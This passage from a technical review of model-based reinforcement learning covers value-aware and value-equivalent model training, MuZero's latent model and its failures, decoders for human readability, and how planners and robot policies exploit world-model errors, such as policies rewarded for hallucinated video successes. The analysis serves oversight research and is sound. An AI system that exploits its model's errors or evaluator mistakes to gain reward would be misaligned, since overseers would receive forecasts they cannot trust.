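*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Each of two options produces one bit of reward followed by ten irrelevant bits. The reward bit is 1 with probability 0.8 for the first option and 0.3 for the second, while each irrelevant bit is 1 with probability 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The model uses a single number per option to predict all eleven bits. Maximum likelihood sets that number near the average, 0.16 for the first option and 0.85 for the second, so a planner picks the worse option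 every time. If the same model is fitted to the reward bit alone, the planner picks the better option. It would also do so if the model had a separate number for the reward bit, so the error comes from combining maximum likelihood with a model that is too small.

### Value-aware learning and value equivalence

In 2017 Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed a loss that compares states by their value. A value function V gives the expected return from each state. The value-aware loss is

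average over recorded transitions of max over V of |V(s′) − E[V(s″)]|²

where s′ is the next state that occurred and E[V(s″)] is the average value of the next states the model predicts. If the cup's colour has no effect on value, a mistake about colour adds nothing to the loss. Half a centimetre at the edge of the table may add a lot.

Nobody knows the true value function while the controller is still learning, so the loss uses the worst case over a set of candidate value functions. This makes training difficult, and a later version uses the controller's latest estimate of V instead. Asadi and colleagues proved that when the candidates include every function up to a certain steepness, the worst-case loss amounts to the Wasserstein distance between predicted and true next states. Getting the value right for so many functions is therefore close to getting the states right, and the model has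 less to learn only when the set is smaller.

Value equivalence, which Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes that choice explicit. The developer picks a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, and training minimises

Σ over π in Π, Σ over V in 𝒱 of ‖E_M[V(s′)] − E_M̂[V(s″)]‖

where M is the real environment and π chooses the actions. If the loss is zero, the model is value-equivalent for those sets. It gives the same average next-step value as reality for every policy and function in them, whatever states it predicts.

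An example shows how much freedom that leaves. Suppose a fast movement has three conceivable outcomes:

| Outcome | True probability | Model's probability | Value | Breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup arrives upright | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Cup breaks | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Arm stops halfway | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The average value is 5 both in reality and in the model, so the model is value-equivalent for this one function. An overseer who looked at the model's rollout would expect the arm to stop safely, but in reality half the cups break. Adding breakage to the set of functions rules this model out, because average breakage is 0.5 in reality and 0 in the model. Here, the two functions together leave only the true probabilities. Wei and colleagues explain that, in general, larger sets of policies and functions leave fewer equivalent models, until only the true one remains.

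Yu and colleagues conclude that a model's fidelity is only meaningful relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes, which they call a "decision contract". An overseer should have a say in what goes into it. The contract can include outcomes that the reward ignores, such as breakage and the distance to a person's hand. If these are left out, a value-aware model is not trained to represent them, and its forecasts will miss anything the reward doesn't cover.

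### How MuZero learns its model

MuZero, the DeepMind program that Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced, is the best-known controller of this kind. Its model has three networks. A representation network turns recent observations into a latent state. A dynamics network takes a latent state and an action and returns a reward and the next latent state. A prediction network takes a latent state and returns a value and a policy, meaning a probability for each possible next action. The program trains them as follows:

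1. Before each move, it encodes the current board or screen and runs a tree search, which tries out branching sequences of actions inside the model. The search favours actions with high estimated values and actions that the policy recommends. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games.
2. It picks an action at random, with more weight on those the search visited more often, carries it out, and stores the observation, the reward and the search results.
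3. For training, it draws a stored moment, encodes the observation, and rolls the dynamics network forward five steps with the actions from the recording.
4. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the recorded one and the predicted policy with the search's visits at that moment. The target for the value is the final result in a board game. In Atari it is the rewards of the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rest.
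5. It adjusts all three networks together to reduce

Σ over k = 0, …, 5 of (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights

No term in MuZero's training loss compares the latent state with the real board or screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". The latent state may encode the position of a chess piece, but only if that helps to predict rewards, values and policies.

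MuZero's results remain the best argument for this approach. It outperformed the leading model-free program in 42 of 57 Atari games, and in Go, chess and shogi it matched the earlier AlphaZero, which had been given the rules. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but with up to 10 seconds per move, its search with the learned model still played as well as one that used the real rules. In Atari, however, extra search helped little beyond about 100 simulations, and the policy network performed well with almost no search.

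### Where MuZero's model fails

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's model separately from the rest of the program. The researchers trained 30 MuZero agents on cart-pole, 30 on a simulated moon landing and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned.

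Errors were close to zero over very short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to the five or ten steps used in training, even for the policy that had gathered the data. The researchers also tried every possible sequence of eight actions in cart-pole and of four in the other two tasks, and found that the model's predictions were worse for sequences the controller was less likely to choose. In cart-pole and the moon landing, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later. Searching deeper in such a model would not reliably find those policies, because their predicted returns are wrong.

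To test whether the model could support planning from scratch, He and colleagues weighted every action equally in the search and replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model. This search worked to some degree in cart-pole, though much less well than the same search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely in the moon landing and Breakout. When they restored the policy's recommendations, planning did modestly better than the policy network alone in cart-pole and the moon landing, and no better in Breakout. The recommendations keep the search close to familiar actions, where the model is most accurate.

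*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) helps explain how MuZero can play well with a weak model. MuZero benefited from planning mostly during training, when the search produced better targets and more useful data. Looking just two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in Go. Long searches in Go gave excellent results, but the policy and value networks guided those searches, so the results don't show that the model can judge arbitrary moves.

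The model is least accurate about actions the controller does not normally take, and these are the actions an overseer is interested in when asking what would happen if the controller acted differently. If the arm never brakes hard near the table's edge, the predicted value of doing so may be badly wrong, and the latent state gives a person no picture in which to spot the mistake. Likelihood-trained models are also unreliable where data are scarce. He et al. suggest that predicting whole observations might help a model generalise from little data, because each recording then provides more information, but they did not test this. Their findings are for plain MuZero and may not hold for versions with additional losses.

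### A loss that prefers the wrong model

More data would not always solve the problem. Jiang analyses a simplified version of MuZero's loss that scores only predicted rewards, and constructs a case in which a wrong model gets a lower loss than the true one. In his example, a robot opens a cupboard, and the cup is on the left or the right with equal probability. The robot then reaches left or right and earns a reward of 1 if it finds the cup. In the recordings, it reached at random. The wrong model always puts the cup in the middle, where reaching either way earns 1/2.

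To compute the loss, we replay the recorded actions in the model and compare its rewards with the recorded ones. The true model draws a side for the cup at random, so its draw matches the recording half the time. Its predicted reward is correct when the sides match and off by 1 when they don't, so its average squared error is 1/2. The wrong model predicts a reward of 1/2, and the recorded reward is either 0 or 1, so its squared error is always 1/4.

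| | Loss | Return of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 1/2 | 1 |
| Wrong model | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The best policy looks first and then reaches for the side where the cup is, which earns a reward of 1 every time. In the wrong model, looking reveals nothing, so the same policy earns 1/2 on average. A planner using that model would choose an option with a guaranteed reward of 0.7 instead, and lose 0.3. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, because the wrong model would still have the lower loss with infinite data.

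This problem comes from comparing randomly sampled rollouts with outcomes in a random environment, and it also undermined Talvitie's self-correction method. *λ-models* (2023) proves a related result, that MuZero's joint training of model and value function is biased in random environments even if the true model is among the candidates. In deterministic environments, MuZero's loss and the value-aware loss with the latest value estimate gave similar results. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to the whole family of value-aware losses. It shows that these losses, as normally used, don't always recover the right model and value function, and it proposes corrections. It also shows that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values accurately, though calibrated probabilistic models still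 have an advantage. That advantage is larger for an overseer than for the planner, because a deterministic model shows only one future even when several are possible.

Jiang's second example is deterministic. A controller makes a series of left or right choices, and the true reward depends only on the last one, with 1 for left and 0 for right. A wrong model tracks the whole series and predicts the correct reward for every series except an unbroken run of rights, for which it predicts 100. With 20 random choices, that run appears in about one in a million recordings, so the reward loss will almost certainly miss the error. A planner will find it immediately, because that run has the highest predicted reward. Likelihood training would expose the wrong model with far less data, since it checks the state after each choice and the model's states are wrong from the first right turn onwards.

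### Changing the weights, the objective or the planner

The other three groups in Wei and colleagues' taxonomy alter different parts of the process. Distribution correction keeps the likelihood but gives some recordings more weight:

maximise the average of w(s, a, s′) · log M̂(s′ | s, a)

The weight w is usually larger for situations that the current policy is likely to encounter. With one such method, Transition Occupancy Matching, agents learned simulated robot tasks faster than with unweighted training and ended with better results. The model still predicts states, so people can still view its forecasts. However, the weighting makes the model less accurate on behaviour that the controller has abandoned, which an overseer may want to ask about. The weights also change during training, so forecasts that were reliable earlier may become less so as training continues.

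Control as inference treats learning a model and learning a policy as one probability problem. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train both on the same objective. At each step of a rollout, they add the logarithm of the reward, suitably scaled, to

log [true probability of the transition / model's probability of the transition]

The second term penalises transitions that the model makes too likely. The true probability is unknown, so a classifier is trained to tell real transitions from generated ones, and its output gives an estimate of the ratio of true to model probability. If the classifier is perfect, the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return, so improving the model or the policy on this objective raises a lower bound on that logarithm.

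In a random environment, the model that maximises this objective multiplies the true probability of each trajectory by that trajectory's return, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a movement is equally likely to earn 9 or 1, the model predicts the better outcome with a probability of 90 percent instead of 50. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this optimism helps the policy to explore, and the correction term keeps it from inflating the bound. That term doesn't correct the rollouts themselves, so a person watching them would see the better outcome nine times out of ten.

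Differentiable planning puts the planner inside the training calculation:

choose M̂ to maximise the true return of π, where π is the policy the planner finds in M̂

One approach is to train the model by calculating how a small change in it would alter the planner's choice and therefore the return. A method of this kind matched Dreamer on two simulated robot tasks with about a tenth of the data. This approach is the most direct answer to objective mismatch, but the least reassuring for a person who wants to read the model, because any prediction is acceptable if it makes the planner act well.

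Some methods in these groups also use self-prediction. The model predicts the latent state that the encoder will produce from the next observation, and training minimises

distance between g(h(s), a) and h(s′)

where h is the encoder and g the latent dynamics. The model doesn't have to reproduce every pixel, but the encoder now helps to set its own target, which is why it can collapse as LeWorldModel's did. Jiang points out a less obvious problem in random environments. A high error may mean that the model is bad, or only that the encoder has kept something that is truly hard to predict, and the loss can't distinguish between the two. Training therefore favours encoders that discard unpredictable things. A person's hand near the cup is hard to predict, and it is also the last thing an overseer would want the model to leave out.

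### When decision-aware training wins

Researchers have directly compared several of the methods that Wei and colleagues review with likelihood-based training. VaGraM weights the error in each state variable by how strongly the estimated value depends on that variable. Policy-Aware Model Learning (PAML) trains the model to give the correct direction for improving the policy. Optimal Model Design (OMD) is a form of differentiable planning.

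| Method | Better than likelihood | No better than likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Value equivalence | Two small grid tasks and cart-pole, with heavily restricted models | |
| VaGraM | Simulated robots, with fewer network layers or distracting variables | Simulated robots, with large networks |
| PAML | Linear control with irrelevant variables | Linear control without them (worse); simulated robots (about equal) |
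| OMD | Cart-pole and one simulated robot, with small models or distracting variables | |

Decision-aware training helps most when the model can't learn everything. A large network on a clean task can learn both the relevant and the irrelevant variables, so training it to focus on the relevant ones gains little. The evidence comes mostly from small simulated tasks. A camera view of a kitchen contains far more irrelevant detail than the few extra state variables in these tasks, which favours decision-aware training, but today's models are also far larger than the ones tested, so it may help them less.

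The value estimate can also be unreliable. It is often badly wrong early in training, which can make the original value-aware loss extremely large. VaGraM avoids this by using the estimate only near states that occurred. Brunzema and colleagues point out that the same weighting could be applied to their multi-step training by multiplying the error at each step by the local steepness of the value function. This would combine accurate long rollouts with a focus on the errors that matter for the decision, but it would still give little or no weight to variables that the reward does not depend on.

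Neither approach can learn a rule that has no examples in the data. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) studies world models written as program code and describes one whose predictions were correct to within a billionth on every test case. Planning with it achieved almost none of the available return, because the code lacked a rule that never applied in the test data. The paper notes that reweighting the loss cannot recover such a rule. If no cup in the recordings went over the edge, the developer needs different recordings, whatever the training objective.

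### Combining the objectives

Developers can train a model on more than one objective. TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2023, is trained to reduce the sum of its errors in predicting the next latent state, the reward and the value. It plans a short sequence of actions in latent space and uses the learned value to estimate the return after that. According to Wei and colleagues, it performed substantially better than the third-generation Dreamer on 104 continuous control tasks with a single set of settings. Larger models also earned higher returns when one controller learned 80 tasks together. Predicting the next latent state gives the model more to learn from than reward and value alone. But TD-MPC2 has no decoder, so an overseer can see the predicted reward and value of each plan but not a picture of what the plan would do.

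With language models, a developer can write the decision-relevant information in plain words. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask an agent at each step to write down what it believes about its environment and which open questions could change its next action. A search then retrieves relevant records from other attempts, and a second language model uses them to correct the beliefs and answer the questions. The agent trains on the resulting text before it learns the task.

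With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success on household tasks described in text to 83.1 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for an agent that first learned to predict the next observation and 74.0 percent for one with no such training. On a simulated shopping site, the figures were 73.4, 67.2 and 59.4 percent. In tests before reinforcement learning, removing the agent's own questions lowered success on the household tasks from 24.7 to 18.0 percent, so choosing what to learn about accounted for a good part of the gain.

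These training texts are both decision-aware and readable, a combination MuZero's latent states lack. But they are not fully reliable. Three language models, voting by majority, judged 80 percent of the texts to be factually supported by the records, and people who checked a small sample found 70 percent were. Cai and colleagues also didn't test whether the trained agent acts on what the texts say, so an overseer can use them to see what the agent was taught, but not to predict what it will do.

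Lee and colleagues drop the forecast altogether. Their system, ForeCritic, helps AI agents that write machine-learning programs choose which of two programs to keep. Running a program can take hours, so other agents use a language model to predict how each one would perform. ForeCritic reads both programs and outputs the probability that each will score higher. The researchers trained it on 5,000 pairs with known results, and it picked the better program in 79.4 percent of 12,438 other pairs, compared with 53 to 62 percent for general-purpose language models.

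The paper also proves that predicting the run first can't beat the best possible direct choice based on the same information, because the prediction is calculated from that information. The theorem covers only ideal selectors, so a real network may still choose better after working through the likely consequences. The experiment doesn't show whether it would, because the general-purpose models had not trained on the 5,000 results, and ForeCritic itself scored only 54.5 percent before training on them. A fair test would train a second model on the same runs to predict what happens in them.

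ForeCritic's probabilities are well calibrated. When it gave one option at least a 90 percent chance of being better, as it did for 38 percent of the pairs, it was right 95.2 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues recommend testing uncertain choices in a real run or referring them to a person. This is a sensible use of an overseer's limited time, but the person receives only a probability that one option is better, with no reason for it and no indication of whether both options are harmful.

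### Whether a decoder makes the model readable

If a value-based model controls well but nobody can interpret it, an obvious remedy is to add a decoder that turns its internal states back into observations. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) did this for two board games, Go on a small board and Gomoku (five in a row), and for three Atari games. The decoder did little harm to playing strength. The version with a decoder was slightly stronger in the board games, and it scored 359 against 383 without one in Breakout and 4,529 against 3,733 in Ms. Pacman. Hamrick and colleagues also found that training MuZero to reconstruct observations made its model slightly more accurate without changing its behaviour much. At least in games, then, adding a decoder doesn't seem to force the controller to play worse.

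In the board games, the decoded pictures showed stones in the right places for familiar positions and stayed clear over short rollouts, but they blurred after about 20 steps. In Atari, small moving objects degraded first. The ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry, and the ball in Breakout was sometimes missing even from the decoded picture of the current screen. The ball is the most important object in the game, but it covers so few pixels that leaving it out hardly affects the reconstruction error. Since the controller still played well, its latent state probably contained information about the ball that the decoder failed to show. An overseer who relied on these pictures could therefore miss an object the controller was reacting to.

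Blur can be useful information. When Guei and colleagues decoded a search tree in Gomoku, legal positions came out clear and impossible ones, such as a stone on an occupied point, came out blurred. A person could see from the blur that the search had reached situations absent from the model's training. But the predicted values for positions beyond the end of the game still indicated confidence, so someone looking only at the values would have had no warning.

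In these experiments the decoder trained together with the rest of the model, so its errors also shaped the latent states. In Breakout, Guei and colleagues got reasonably accurate pictures only after giving reconstruction a large weight and adding a self-prediction loss. With smaller weights, the pictures were mostly wrong. A decoder added to a finished model doesn't shape the latent states. It can recover only what they contain and tends to fill in the rest with whatever usually appears in such scenes, so if the model never represented the person's hand, the decoder may draw an empty table.

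A developer who expects an overseer to rely on the pictures should therefore train the decoder from the beginning and give extra weight to small objects that matter for safety. Alternatively, the developer could leave the planner's model as it is and train a separate forecasting model by likelihood. Its forecasts could cover things that the planner's model ignores, though they wouldn't explain why the planner chose an action. If the forecast shows the arm hitting a hand while the planner's predicted value stays high, the overseer has a good reason to stop the arm.

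## Keeping the planner from exploiting the model's mistakes

A planner that searches for the highest predicted return also finds plans whose return the model overestimates. This happens even if the model's errors average out to zero, because the planner is more likely to choose a plan when the model overestimates its return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a learned model will almost always misrank some policies, so builders try to limit how much a planner or policy can gain from the model's errors.

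### Why searching makes errors worse

Suppose 100 ways of carrying the cup would all really earn a return of 8. The model's prediction for each is off by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which will be about 10.5, and then earns 8. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected overestimate depends only on how many plans the planner compares:

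| Equally good plans compared | Overestimate for the chosen plan (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Lu and colleagues found signs of it in visual planners. Adding more candidate plans kept improving the choice when they scored plans by their true outcomes, but the improvement levelled off when they scored the same plans by the model's predictions. This was probably because more candidates also meant more near-ties, in which the model's errors determined which plan was chosen.

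If the plans differ in true return, part of the winner's predicted lead over the average plan is real. That part is about half when the true returns have the same standard deviation as the model's errors, and a tenth when their standard deviation is a third as large. As a search throws out the plainly bad plans, the true returns of the remaining plans vary less relative to the errors, so a smaller share of the winner's lead is real.

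In practice, similar plans have similar errors, so 1,000 plans offer fewer than 1,000 independent chances of an error that makes a plan look too good. But errors can be systematic, and a search that keeps moving towards high predictions will follow a systematic error further each round, as will policy training over many updates. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that errors in policy training compound along trajectories the policy chooses, and that a fixed model fails most often in the states a changed policy visits.

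The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, so an overseer who sees only that plan sees the forecast most likely to be too high. Tests on ordinary recordings don't measure how large the overestimate is, because those recordings weren't chosen for their high predicted returns.

### Replanning and short rollouts

Replanning after each action limits the effect of model errors, as it did in the maze task, but it doesn't help if the first action breaks the cup. It also doesn't help much against a systematic error. If the model always predicts a gentle stop where there is a jolt, the planner will choose the same movement again after every observation.

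When a policy trains inside a model, no real observations correct the model's predictions during a rollout, so builders keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO). MBPO starts each rollout from a recorded state, lets the current policy act in the model for a few steps, and trains the policy on a mixture of real and generated steps. The starting states come from all parts of the recordings, so the policy can practise the end of a task without the model having to predict everything before it.

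The theoretical guarantee of improvement for MBPO was at first so cautious that it supported using real data alone. The theory justified using the model only after it included a measured estimate of how well the model generalises. In experiments, MBPO needed less data than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones. It also worked on tasks long enough to make other model-based methods fail entirely.

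The drawback, as with Dreamer's short rollouts, is heavy reliance on the value estimate at the end. With γ = 0.99, that estimate keeps 95 percent of its weight after five steps, and it can also be too high. At 20 commands per second, five steps last a quarter of a second, which is long enough to train a policy but too short for an overseer to see where the cup is going.

### Ensembles and penalties for doubt

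An ensemble of networks gives the planner some information about where the model may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a method that plans with such an ensemble. Each network predicts a probability distribution over next states, which represents randomness in the world. Disagreement between the networks reflects what they have not learned.

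*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes how PETS scores a sequence of actions. PETS draws many possible next states, called particles, from the predicted distribution, then repeats the prediction from each particle until the end of the plan. The score is the average reward over the particles, so a plan that scores well under only one network loses much of its advantage. On the simulated half-cheetah, PETS needed 1/8 as many samples as one leading model-free method and 1/125 as many as another.

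Averaging does not treat doubt itself as bad. If half the particles end in a spectacular success and half in a mediocre result, the plan can still win. MOPO, a method for learning from a fixed dataset, subtracts a penalty for doubt:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose a fast movement has a predicted return of 9 and a total doubt of 3, while a slow one has 8 and 0.5. With λ = 1 the scores are 6 and 7.5, so the slow movement wins. With λ = 0.2 they are 8.4 and 7.9, and the fast one wins. The builder's choice of λ thus decides how the arm moves, and an overseer should know what it is.

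If the penalty is at least as large as the damage from the model's error, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return. *MOPO* (2020) proves that the resulting policy can then do about as well as any policy that keeps to states with little uncertainty. In practice, nobody knows the true error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that the original method instead used a rule of thumb based on how much noise the networks predicted, and that later work tried other measures taken from the ensemble. The guarantee holds only if the penalty based on these estimates is large enough to cover the damage from the true error. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty to train policies for real robots.

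MOReL uses a cut-off instead. If the networks' predictions for a state and action differ by more than a threshold, the rollout jumps to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *MOReL* (2020) proves a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, and shows that no method that learns from a fixed dataset can improve on this limit in the worst case.

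The cut-off is easier to oversee than the penalty. A person can read HALT as "the data do not cover what happens next", but a penalised return of 6 could mean either a poor plan or a good plan with high uncertainty. A builder who uses penalties should therefore show the predicted return and the uncertainty separately.

Neither method detects an error that all the networks share. If no cup in the recordings fell off the table, every network may predict that the cup stops at the edge. Because their predictions agree, u is small, and a plan that breaks the cup gets almost no penalty.

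### Pessimistic models and familiar behaviour

Pessimism can also go into the dynamics. The policy then solves

maximise over π the minimum over M̂ of J(π, M̂)

where J is the expected return and M̂ ranges over models that fit the recordings about equally well. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) approximates this by changing the learned model during training so that the current policy does worse in it. If the recordings leave open whether a hard stop spills the cup, this model will tend to spill it.

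Rollouts from such a model are stress tests, and an overseer who mistakes them for forecasts will reject sound plans. They could be useful if labelled as stress tests, and *RAMBO-RL* proposes generating worst-case trajectories to interpret a policy. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video world model towards failures and checks which recorded robot trajectories still succeed. It then retrains the policy on 40 successful demonstrations per task, giving full weight to those that still succeed under this test and a tenth of that weight to the others. Over 20 trials per task, the retrained policy succeeded more often than one trained with equal weight on all demonstrations. The method caught demonstrations that had worked partly by luck, which an ordinary success rate would not show.

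Another defence is to keep the policy close to behaviour already in the data, where the model has had the most training. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes combining this with short rollouts when refining a pretrained robot policy, and MuZero's search is similarly biased towards moves its policy already rates as likely. This defence makes oversight easier than most others do, because people have already seen similar behaviour and the model predicts its results more accurately. But it also prevents large improvements, and if the robot handled cups carelessly in the recorded data, it will probably do so under the new policy too.

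### Consensus among checkpoints

Lu and colleagues apply the idea of an ensemble directly to the planner's choice. They train the same model three times with different random seeds, and each resulting checkpoint predicts a cost for every plan. They rescale each checkpoint's costs to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that none dominates, and pick the plan with the lowest

average of the three costs + β × standard deviation of the three costs

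with β = 1. On block-pushing with LeWorldModel, where the controller replanned as it went, the results over 250 test scenes were:

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Original model | 88.0% |
| One checkpoint after further training | 89.6% |
| One checkpoint, three times as many candidate plans | 89.3% |
| One model with the three checkpoints' weights averaged | 89.6% |
| Consensus without the disagreement penalty | 90.8% |
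| Consensus with the penalty | 92.0% |

Tripling the search with a single checkpoint didn't help, as the optimizer's curse predicts. The 2.4-point gain over one checkpoint has an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 4.5, and block-pushing was the most favourable case. Consensus did better in six of the nine planned comparisons, with the average gain of half a point mentioned earlier. Consensus also takes three times as much computation. On one task with a larger model, a planning call took 74 seconds instead of 24.

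The gains are small because the checkpoints make mostly the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that, on the best plans, the correlation between two checkpoints' errors was about 0.8 for block-pushing with LeWorldModel and above 0.9 for several other tasks. At 0.8, averaging three checkpoints reduces the typical error by only 7 percent, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it by 11 percent. If the errors were independent, averaging three would reduce it by 42 percent. Mixing checkpoints from different training methods lowered the correlation in all six combinations of model and task, and the choices seemed to improve, though no single improvement was statistically clear.

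The same correlation limits how much an overseer can learn by evaluating the winning plan with a second checkpoint that took no part in the search. If the two checkpoints' errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, and the planner's model overestimates the best of 100 equally good plans by 2.5 standard deviations, the second checkpoint will still overestimate it by about 2 standard deviations. A useful check needs a model that was trained on different data or is of a different kind, rather than one that differs only in its random seed.

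### Long rollouts without pessimism

Most of these defences shorten rollouts, penalise uncertainty, or both. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, first released in December 2025, challenges both practices with a method called NEUBAY. It trains an ensemble of 100 models, treats each as a possible version of the world, and uses the same model throughout each rollout. The policy takes the history so far as input, so it can learn to infer which version it is in. It maximises the average return over all versions rather than the worst-case return.

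A simple example in the paper shows how pessimism can lead to worse choices. A player chooses between two slot machines, but the recordings cover only the first, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty about the second is about ten times as large, so a strong enough penalty makes the player stay with the first machine forever, even if the second is much better. NEUBAY's player tries the second machine briefly, then keeps playing whichever pays more.

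Without a penalty, the most dangerous error is an inflated value estimate at the end of the rollout. Longer rollouts reduce the weight of that estimate. With γ = 0.99, the weight falls from 95 percent after five steps to about 8 percent after 256. Layer normalisation keeps the predicted states from diverging, and a rollout ends when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. In most tasks, the longer rollouts ran for 64 to 512 steps.

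The tests covered 33 datasets of simulated robot tasks:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY's average score | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set new best scores on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On D4RL locomotion it scored 80.1, ahead of MOPO (70.3) and RAMBO (68.9). When the researchers ended rollouts at a much lower level of disagreement, the score fell to 22.5 as value estimates became inflated. With 5 models instead of 100, the score fell to 65.9.

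These results refute the general claim that long rollouts ruin a policy unless it is trained to be pessimistic, but they don't show that model errors are harmless. NEUBAY still uses disagreement to decide when to stop a rollout, much as MOReL does, but it then adds an estimate of the remaining value instead of a penalty. It was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 datasets with decent but narrow recordings, and on one of these, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Recordings of a robot doing one job the same way every time are narrow in this sense. The researchers also tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in this field but isn't an option for someone who can't safely test a robot. They suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

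An overseer gets rollouts long enough to be useful, and can see a range of possible futures by running the same policy in many of the 100 models. But the policy's behaviour depends on everything it has seen in the episode, and it may experiment after deployment. Experimenting is riskier with the arm than with a slot machine, where only a coin is at stake, because an untried way of stopping the arm may break a cup.

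### Robot policies trained inside video models

Exploitation has become a practical problem for vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Training them by trial and error on real robots is slow and risky, so developers train them inside a video world model instead, using a separate reward model to classify whether the generated video shows success. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes mismatches it calls hallucinations, in which the video shows a clean grasp but the real robot misses the object when given the same commands. Training then rewards the commands that produce the false success.

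The model's errors tend to inflate the predicted success rates of weak policies most. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated and true outcomes for four policies on three tasks that require two robot arms. On the line fitted to an ordinary world model's results, a policy that never succeeds has a predicted success rate of nearly 9 percent, because the model's videos showed completed tasks after failed grasps. After training that targeted such errors, the average error in predicted success rates fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

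*WoVR* uses two defences that resemble MBPO's short rollouts and the learning loop's fresh data. Some rollouts start from recorded moments just before the policy usually fails, called keyframes. Partway through training, the developers also run the improved policy in the real environment and retrain the world model on the new recordings. On two sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, the original policy succeeded 50.0 percent of the time, and training in the world model gave:

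| Recordings used for the world model | Keyframe starts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 of the original policy | Yes | 75.8% |
| 2,500 of the original policy | Yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the original, 1,000 of the improved policy | No | 79.7% |
| 1,500 of the original, 1,000 of the improved policy | Yes | 82.5% |

With the same number of recordings, including some from the improved policy added 5 points. Using keyframes added 2.8 points. Most of the improvement came from practising in a reasonably stable world model in the first place. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) also found that the world model's quality limits the gain. On one set of tasks, success rose by 0.8 points with its weakest world model and by 33.4 points with its best.

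*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends keyframes to long tasks. It divides packing a phone into four stages, starts rollouts from recorded states at the beginning of each stage, and rewards each stage separately. Success on the real robot rose from 30 to 75 percent. The rollouts are short by design, so they don't show an overseer how a sloppy first stage would affect the fourth.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the rollouts but reduce the reward for unreliable ones. They train a detector to estimate how far each eight-frame clip departs from what would really happen, and use its score H, between 0 and 1, in

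adjusted reward = (1 − α·H) × reward

This lowers the reward for a false success, but a false failure keeps its reward of zero, so good actions that the video wrongly shows failing get no credit. Average success on three sets of LIBERO tasks rose from 48.7 percent for the original policy to 63.7 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for the same training without the detector. On one of the three sets, the detector lowered success from 64.0 to 61.6 percent at the standard α of 0.3, but raised it to 66.2 percent at α = 1. On a real robot, the policy trained with the detector succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, against 27 for the original policy and 29 for the policy trained without the detector. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

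The detector may be more useful to an overseer than the extra success. Chen and colleagues asked people to label 50 clips as hallucinated or not. Given one clip of each kind, the detector rated the hallucinated one as less reliable about 94 percent of the time. A standard image-quality score did so only 31 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The hallucinated clips tended to look better than the others, so judging a forecast by its sharpness may mislead people.

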